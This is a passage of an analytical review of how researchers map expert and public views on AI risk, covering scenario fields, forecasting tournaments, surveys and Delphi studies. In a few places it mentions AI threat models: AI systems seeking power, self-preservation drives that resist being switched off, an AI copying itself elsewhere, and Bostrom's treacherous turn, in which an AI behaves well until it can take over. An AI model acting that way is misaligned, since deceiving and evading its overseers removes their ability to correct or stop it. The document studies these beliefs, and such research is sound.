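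Both configurations are consistent and would change what a government should do. But the literature has not overlooked either. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy accommodates both, and an earlier GO-Science report warned that a few companies controlling highly advanced AI would have enormous power. This analysis therefore shows a gap among five people, which is a much smaller finding than a gap in the literature.

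Some of the 14 configurations are probably empty because they have little bearing on decisions people face now. In six of them, AI arrives more than 50 years from now or never. In one of these, it arrives after 2076, surpasses everyone within months, behaves as intended and causes failures that society can't correct. That view is consistent, but few people would write a paper defending it.

### Scenarios from the British government and a think tank

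The UK government developed its 2023 AI scenarios using morphological analysis and expert workshops. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, removed implausible or incoherent combinations, and kept a shortlist of 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

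None of those five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The team deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would challenge officials and leave room for new policies to improve matters. The report says explicitly that better futures are plausible, so the lack of a hopeful, cooperative one in the set doesn't mean the experts considered it impossible. In the 2026 update, GO-Science added a more balanced scenario, *Augmented Growth*, in which international standards keep AI mostly secure and the economy booms.

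The update also shows how the choice of questions limits what a field can contain. One of the five questions used in 2023 covered both how much people use AI and its effect on jobs, so the field could not distinguish heavy use that replaces workers from heavy use that mostly helps them, as in *Augmented Growth*. After reviewers' comments, GO-Science made the effect on jobs a separate question.

A combination can also disappear between editions. One of the 2023 scenarios had the highest score for capability but only 2 out of 5 for use. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use, and none combines very capable AI with little use, although GO-Science acknowledges that this could happen.

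CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a larger field for its 2025 scenarios on advanced AI. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether a method of aligning very capable AI exists, and whether the United States and China are in an escalating race. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG removed combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and its account gives four exclusions with reasons:

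- No automated AI research and no method of alignment, because misalignment matters less if AI remains weak.
- An escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because AI would probably not become so urgent a matter of national security.
- Powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more useful for planning.
- One developer at least a year ahead of all others, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement.

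These four rules alone would leave 210 combinations. CFG grouped what remained into about ten stories and later revised them with outside experts.

CFG excluded the combination of open models and no misuse for lack of relevance, a ground that is not among Ritchey's three. It states that it did not exclude the combination for being unlikely. Excluding it is reasonable when the aim is a short list of warnings for policymakers. It would be a mistake when the aim is to find unexamined views, because some opponents of strict regulation expect a future in which powerful open models are widely available and cause little harm.

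The rule that serious rivalry requires rapid progress in AI is more doubtful, because GO-Science kept a scenario in which AI progress slows, countries cooperate little, and geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. The two organisations define rivalry differently, though, so their experts' judgments don't directly contradict each other.

Because CFG published its reasons, readers can make this comparison and also find mistakes. CFG's list of questions defines a narrow American lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes the lead as at least one year. In the rule about open models, the text excludes the case without misuse, while the code printed with it appears to exclude the case with misuse. GO-Science removed 19 combinations but does not list them in its method chapter, so readers can't check its judgments.

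### The Kilian study

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built a much larger field. Its 14 questions, which they call dimensions, fall into three groups:

- **The technology:** capability, speed of transition, how widely AI spreads, timeline, technical approach, and what accelerates progress.
- **Its social setting:** competition between countries and companies, the dominant kind of risk, and the main technical safety problem.
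- **Control:** safety techniques, who develops advanced AI, in which region, international governance, and companies' safety standards.

Each question has three or four possible answers. The paper reports 47 answers in total but lists 46, and the 46 produce its figure of 15,116,544 configurations.

The researchers surveyed people at AI companies, universities and organisations working on existential risk, and recruited others through online forums about AI alignment. They received 79 responses about how likely each answer was and 42 about how much impact it would have on society and security. Some respondents worked at leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Respondents reported their own level of expertise, and those with only basic knowledge gave the most varied ratings.

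| Answer | Impact (0–100) | Likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days) | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems seek influence or power | 84 | 65 |
| Human-level AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Human-level AI in 20–40 years | 59 | 66 |
| First developed in the United States, Europe or allied countries | 20 | 78 |
| Slow transition | 20 | 33 |
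| International cooperation between countries and companies | 13 | 37 |

Respondents thought a fast takeoff would matter more than anything else on the list, but they considered it less likely than a moderate one, which scored 55 for likelihood. They thought several companies or countries would probably reach advanced AI, rather than a single secret project. Kilian and colleagues take these answers as a sign that researchers were moving away from the classic story of one AI suddenly taking over.

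The likelihood scores can't be combined like probabilities. The scores for the three possible timelines add up to 151, because respondents rated each answer separately. Some participants complained that the options were not all mutually exclusive, and the researchers told them to judge each one independently.

The step that should have removed incompatible pairs has a more serious problem. The survey did not ask anyone whether two answers could both be true. Instead, the researchers gave each pair the average of its two separate ratings. For example, AI with fully human-level abilities scored 51 for likelihood and a competitive but continuous takeoff scored 55, so the pair scored 53. If these scores were probabilities, the pair could score at most 51, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone.

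Averaging also can't detect a contradiction. The paper defines one kind of dominant risk, misuse, as a world in which "alignment is under control". It defines one technical safety problem, goal alignment, as a problem that people are unable to solve. These definitions conflict, yet the answers scored 62 and 74 for likelihood, so the pair averages 68, higher than most single answers.

The paper reports that 1,120 pairs of answers remained after redundant and inconsistent ones were removed, but the only incompatible pairs it describes removing are those that match an answer with itself. The 46 answers can form only 981 pairs across different questions, or 1,035 if pairs from the same question are included, so the reported total must include some duplicates or something other than simple pairs.

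A clustering program then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario from each:

- **Balancing Act:** AI develops slowly and takes more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change:** Large companies compete, and society can't keep up.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** Powerful abilities emerge from many connected systems.
- **Emergence:** A sudden takeoff happens during an arms race.

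Similar scores are a poor reason to put two answers in the same scenario. Fast takeoff and an arms race both have high impact, but this doesn't show that one makes the other more likely. Grouping answers by score may also explain some odd combinations in *Accelerating Change*, where governance and safety standards are fairly good despite intense competition. Kilian and colleagues present such combinations as a benefit, because other scenarios rarely include them. They might be right, but the method gives no reason to think that the combination is coherent, because it groups answers by how similar their ratings are.

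The study is more useful as a survey of separate opinions and as a long list of questions that another team could assess properly. At two minutes each, a group would need about 33 hours to judge all 981 pairs, which is a lot of time but feasible for a project meant to map 15 million futures.

### Describing known risks by their dimensions

A list of dimensions can also describe risks that people already recognise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven questions to describe each of six such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

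| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the harm? | Intentional; unintentional |
| Did the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Competent; incompetent |
| Who causes the harm? | Humans; AI; both |
| How many agents are involved? | One; several |
| What is the causal path? | Linear; non-linear |
| Who is affected? | Those directly involved; outsiders as well |
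| Is the harm a direct effect? | First-order; second-order |

These answers give 192 possible profiles, but Chin starts from known risks, works out their profiles, and does not search the rest. The method is meant to match precautions to the features of a risk. For instance, screening customers may help against intentional misuse, while harm from many interacting systems calls for a map of how they interact. Chin then traces each risk step by step from its source to the people harmed, which a profile alone does not show.

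Even a familiar risk can be hard to classify. Chin classifies the risk from chemical and biological weapons as confined mainly to those directly involved. But the victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be bystanders, so "outsiders as well" seems the better answer. An analyst using the 192 profiles to look for neglected risks would start with that risk misclassified, and might report a gap where one of the best-known risks belongs.

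### Contradictions that pairs miss

Every pair in a configuration can be compatible even though the whole is impossible. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth question to the worked field: will AI far beyond human level exist within 50 years? Now take these three answers:

- AI matches the top humans within 10 years.
- It far surpasses them months later.
- AI far beyond human level will not exist within 50 years.

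These statements contradict one another only when all three are combined. AI could arrive soon and improve slowly, or arrive late and improve quickly, and the third statement could hold in either case. Five of the 70 surviving configurations have both early arrival and gains within months, and a pairwise check would accept all five with "no" as the answer to the new question.

CFG checked groups of three conditions as well as pairs, and this led it to exclude the combination of a clear leader, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. With an agreement, an international consortium could be a year ahead while the United States and China remained close behind. CFG assumed that without an agreement, the leader would have to be American or Chinese. A company from a third country could still satisfy all three conditions, so the exclusion rests on an empirical judgment, not a logical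 contradiction.

Checking triples is practical for a large field but hardly worthwhile for a small one. The worked field has 171 triples and only 108 configurations, so the analyst could simply read every configuration. The field built by Kilian and colleagues has 12,856 triples, which is more than a workshop could discuss but far fewer than its 15 million configurations. Checking every triple would still miss contradictions that appear only when four answers are combined.

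Trying to catch more conflicts with the pairwise check can rule out configurations that are possible. Ritchey warns that beginners make this mistake by looking for conflicts between every two questions, including those connected only through a third. Excluding "months" with "corrects failures in time" is arguably an example, because that conflict matters mainly when systems misbehave.

### Counting and validating configurations

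The number of surviving configurations depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the answers. Splitting "10–50 years" into "10–25" and "25–50" raises the total in the worked field from 70 to 95. Ritchey suggests merging neighbouring answers when every judgment about them is the same. In the worked field this applies to the two earlier arrival dates, to "years" and "decades", and to ordinary regulation and licensing. Merging each pair leaves 15 configurations.

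So the same three exclusions can leave 95, 70 or 15 configurations, depending on how the answers are divided. A report that "most combinations of views remain unexamined" would mean little without an explanation of why the answers were divided that way. The smallest number isn't automatically the best, because merging answers can hide disagreements. For example, people disagree strongly about whether AI will arrive in eight years or thirty, and merging those dates would hide that.

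The method has also narrowed AI futures much less than it usually narrows other problems. Ritchey reports that 1% to 10% of configurations survive in most models, though often more in models of the distant future, where it is harder to rule anything out. GO-Science kept 13 of its 32 combinations, and CFG's four stated rules keep 210 of its 512, about 41% in each case. In the worked field, 65% survive. GO-Science then reduced its 13 scenarios to five with the help of a vote, and CFG reduced its much longer list by grouping similar stories. In both cases, after the consistency test, people chose the final scenarios for being varied, interesting or useful.

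There is little evidence that the method gives reliable results. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* shows that many people have used it, which is evidence of its flexibility more than its accuracy. *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers* reports a more controlled comparison, in which 102 first-year engineering students used morphological analysis, brainstorming alone or a set of design heuristics to solve an open-ended problem. Such an experiment can test whether the method helps beginners produce good ideas, but not whether experts exclude the right combinations of answers about AI.

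A better test would be to give the same questions and definitions to several groups working separately. If they excluded mostly the same pairs, readers could have some confidence in the surviving configurations. If a sceptical group and a worried group excluded different pairs, the differences would be worth studying because they would show which combinations each side finds unthinkable. The organisers could also plant a few contradictions involving three answers and see whether anyone noticed.

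Even a reliable field would not show which configuration a government should prepare for. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, and GO-Science left likelihood out of scope. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as a wider gap: researchers have become better at writing scenarios but have few methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, advises keeping an open mind about combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird". That is good advice for the search, but someone who finds an empty configuration still needs an argument that it might be true, and then an estimate of how likely it is.

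## What surveys show about which answers go together

A morphological field lists the combinations of answers that people could hold, and surveys can show which ones they do hold. If answers to different component questions vary independently, most of the possible combinations should have some adherents. If the answers are strongly correlated, nearly everyone will hold one of a few combinations, and one of a person's answers will be enough to guess most of the others.

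If answers go together in bundles, cruxes would be harder to find. Someone who stops believing that AI systems will have goals of their own might then change several other answers too. Or all of those answers might come from a general outlook, in which case changing one wouldn't change the others.

### Correlations and clusters

Suppose a survey has three yes-or-no questions, and half of the respondents say yes to each. If the answers are independent, each of the eight possible combinations should contain about an eighth of the respondents. If each person's answer to one question determines their answers to the other two, two combinations contain half the respondents each. Each question's percentages are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only those can't tell whether the answers go together.

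When people answer on a scale, analysts usually calculate a correlation, written *r*, for each pair of questions. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means answers to one question don't tend to rise or fall with answers to the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for, which is 25% when *r* is 0.5.

Even strong correlations don't prove that people form camps. If 100 people were spread evenly along a line from very calm to very worried, and each answered every question according to their place on it, every correlation would be nearly perfect, yet no gap would separate one group from another. Analysts can look for such gaps with cluster analysis, in which a program measures how much each pair of people differ in their answers and groups similar people together. The program will split even the evenly spread people into two groups if the analyst asks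 for two, so the analyst also has to check that people are much closer to their own group than to the other.

### Two outlooks among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for answers that tend to go together among people who study or build AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Of those emailed, 111 (about a tenth) responded.

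Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts, then turned the nine leading objections into survey statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

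| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
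| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

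The abstract gives 78% for the statement about researchers' concern, and the results give 77%.

Safety researchers and academics are only 0.36 points apart on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn it off. Carlsmith and the superforecasters likewise differed most over whether people could recover. However, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven people, too few for reliable averages.

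Field then drew a network linking statements whose answers correlated at 0.25 or more, and found two groups of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect self-preservation drives and to think that researchers should be concerned. Views about the welfare of AI systems had little connection with either group.

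These bundles group statements, and the survey does not establish that respondents divide into two camps. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another, so respondents could easily hold views from both bundles. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite bundles. Someone could reasonably think that newspapers exaggerate a danger that engineers should still work on.

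The share of respondents who agree with all three "tool" answers would help show how closely those answers go together. If the answers were independent, about 6% of respondents (37% × 43% × 35%) would agree with all three. If they overlapped as much as the percentages allow, 35% would. Field does not report this share or any grouping of respondents.

Interviews with AI users also gave little sign that people divide into separate camps. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewed users of the company's model Claude in 159 countries. Hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person. An Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by using AI on contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. The participants had chosen to use Claude, so the sample probably included few people who reject AI altogether.

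### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew several AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which is too low, because the 63% whom Field counts as unfamiliar include people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

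The people least familiar with such terms were also the least concerned. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, a good introductory course would narrow the disagreement more than searching for cruxes would.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The clearest contrast involved familiarity with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

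Even a strong link would have several possible explanations. People may read about safety because they are already worried. Working in safety could also give people both the vocabulary and the worry. The survey's safety researchers, about seven people, averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn AI off, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all of them knew the term, and the 15% of familiar people who agreed were three out of 20, removing the safety researchers would leave three out of 13, or 23%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar people would then shrink from 26 points to 18.

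An experiment within the survey came closer to testing cause and effect. Field assigned each respondent at random to read one of four texts:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline.

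Respondents rated the nine statements again after the reading. Concern rose slightly, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely need to hear the argument, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past it.

People don't seem to need the vocabulary to hold the belief, either. While 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, so at least 14% accepted a central part of the idea without being familiar with the term. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as easily reverse the argument and say that worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

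### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much longer exercise, provides better evidence about how forecasts go together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, over four stages, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

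The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the most.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians. The experts in the table are AI specialists. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it reduces the population below 5,000.

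| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Views varied within each group, so whether someone is an AI expert or a superforecaster is a poor guide to their individual view. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, which is less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts and lower than the superforecasters' median. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put it at 0.088%.

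Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Beliefs about alignment can't explain this, since they have no obvious bearing on nuclear war. Some people may see the world as more dangerous in general, or be more willing to give rare events a sizeable probability. Community membership could also contribute. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern.

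A follow-up survey tested whether the disagreement about extinction came from disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive. Superforecasters who responded gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 2%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the two groups gave medians of 1% and 6%. The experts' estimate fell only from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after AGI arrived. These figures are only roughly comparable because the follow-up did not define extinction.

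Probabilities and priorities were less closely connected than one might expect, and two people can differ tenfold on the probability of extinction yet agree on which risk the next researcher should work on. When Hadshar and the Institute compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

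### Agreement about the near future

The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators. If they had seen the present very differently, they should also have disagreed about the next few years.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this may be because participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views when they could not soon be proved wrong. The worried forecasters also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

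A more charitable explanation is that some people who worry about AI expect what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. They would expect few visible signs of trouble in the early years, so they could honestly make the same forecasts for 2024 as people who think AI is harmless. In that case, near-term agreement would be little evidence about bias either way, and near-term events would be poor cruxes.

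### Accuracy and concern

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, after their answers became known. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
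| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the scored questions. The experts were less wrong about AI progress but further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. A simple rule that extended existing trends beat the typical individual in either group.

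The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy was not associated with higher or lower estimates.

This test had limited power to find a connection, since it combined questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. Accuracy on AI alone might be more relevant, but the four results in the table largely reflect one surprise, how fast language models improved. Someone who predicted that correctly may still be wrong about whether people could control a much more capable system.

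Concern did vary with reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other participants' forecasts. People with higher scores gave lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they form a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with one another rather than good judgment.

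### Forecasts of faster AI progress

In August 2025, METR and the Institute published a pilot study that separated two steps in the argument about AI speeding up its own development. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could easily have changed the medians.

One link was whether progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power that developers use with improvements in their algorithms. The median expert gave this speedup a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

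METR then asked both groups to suppose that by 2027 AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians converged to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median moved. A similar result on a benchmark of day-long tasks would have changed neither group's forecast much, because many participants already expected it.

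The other link was whether faster progress would transform society. The outcomes included global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Superforecasters put the probability of each below 0.5%, and experts put it above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Even if an observation nearly settled whether progress would accelerate, the groups would disagree about the consequences almost as much as before.

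Part of that remaining gap may exist because the two groups interpreted the condition differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the largest effects, which is closer to a causal disagreement.

### The expert panel

Every month since 2025, the Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

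The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI has since solved one, well before the deadline, as Patel reported when he changed his forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated how important AI is likely to be by 2040, using a ten-point scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

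| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average importance, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year when AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

In the tournament, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did and were less worried about it. On the panel, they expected progress at least as fast as the experts did but were still the most optimistic group. The public expected the slowest progress and was the least optimistic. Across these groups, at least, expecting rapid progress does not go with expecting harm.

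The forecasts were also close for AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional, the figures imply that experts saw an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of about 40%, which is half of 80%.

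### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August 2026, according to a Korean-language summary (PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed about the future, with 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

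Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the other adults said that it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers fed people's answers into an economic model, and the median implied US growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for the employees and 5.4% for the other adults. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

On average, employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and other working adults expected 28%. The two groups may not disagree, because each person was estimating for their own job. A programmer who says 90% and a nurse who says 10% could both be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery allows a better comparison because it is about the same event for everyone.

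In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar in strength in the two groups. The groups seem to share a causal belief about automation and unemployment but differ in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so a debate between them about labour economics would probably not address their disagreement. However, the link comes from comparing different people's answers, and nobody had to say that one causes the other. General pessimism about work could produce the same pattern.

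### Reasons, respondents and missing questions

A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show why someone chose it. Two people might agree that we can always turn AI off, one because they believe data centres have switches and the other because they believe no AI would resist. Only the first would have to reconsider after learning that an AI had copied itself elsewhere. Written explanations help, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them from forecasters, but forecasters may write their reasons after settling on a number.

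People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not respond. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Institute's announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers would be unusually open to strange ideas. Anthropic's employees chose to work at a company whose leaders expect rapid progress, and many of them presumably benefit financially if it comes. Such selection doesn't make their answers wrong, but it can create a gap between two groups.

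Analysts can also misread a question they wrote themselves. The panel's organisers asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each of three scenarios for the speed of AI progress, and at first reported the answers as each scenario's probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of colleagues to call it slow. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected its report.

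Views are hardest to find when no question covers them. The tournament's main questions on AI risk were about numbers of deaths, so participants who expected people to survive under permanent AI rule had nowhere to record that view. Field did invite comments. One respondent thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, and saw the danger in slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically.

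Both could consistently agree that AI will remain a tool and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which would put one answer in each of Field's bundles. Their view is close to the neglected configurations among the 108, in which AI behaves as intended and society doesn't correct the resulting failures. None of the nine statements mentions misuse or gradual social damage, so the survey can't show how common that view is. Adding a statement such as "AI that does what its owners want could still cause a catastrophe" would be an easy way to find out.

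## Delphi studies and the difference between consensus and understanding

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the panel's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. An ordinary survey asks people each question once, without showing them other people's answers.

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *Delphi* (2016), an early RAND project tried to combine horse-racing tips into forecasts that would beat any single tipster's. Tipsters publish forecasts daily and the races settle them within 24 hours, so the researchers could check their results quickly. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others then developed Delphi. They kept the experts apart because arguing face to face in front of peers often gets in the way of real debate.

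Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the Delphi method. The group sees opinions without names attached. The organisers control the feedback, which is usually a statistical summary of the previous round. The group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median, so members don't have to agree on a joint answer.

Helmer set out a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), published under his full surname, Helmer-Hirschberg. After each round, the organisers find the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. If the middle half expects AI to match the top humans between 2032 and 2045, the organisers ask an expert who says 2080 for a reason, but not one who says 2040, even if that answer was a guess.

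### Consensus or a map of the disagreement

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wanted the most reliable consensus a group of experts could give. This aim makes sense for questions with one right answer, but many policy questions don't have one. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, in which the organisers look for the full range of options, the arguments for and against each, and the assumptions behind them. In another variant, disaggregative Delphi, analysts group experts who give similar answers and report each group's view separately.

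Suppose five experts put a risk at 2% and five put it at 40%. If a consensus Delphi ended with those estimates, it would report a median of 21%, which none of the experts believes. Policy and disaggregative Delphis, unlike consensus ones, are designed to map a disagreement. In a policy Delphi, researchers would ask each side for its reasons, and in a disaggregative Delphi, they would report two camps.

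### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far aimed mainly to set priorities. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

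The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity and for misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
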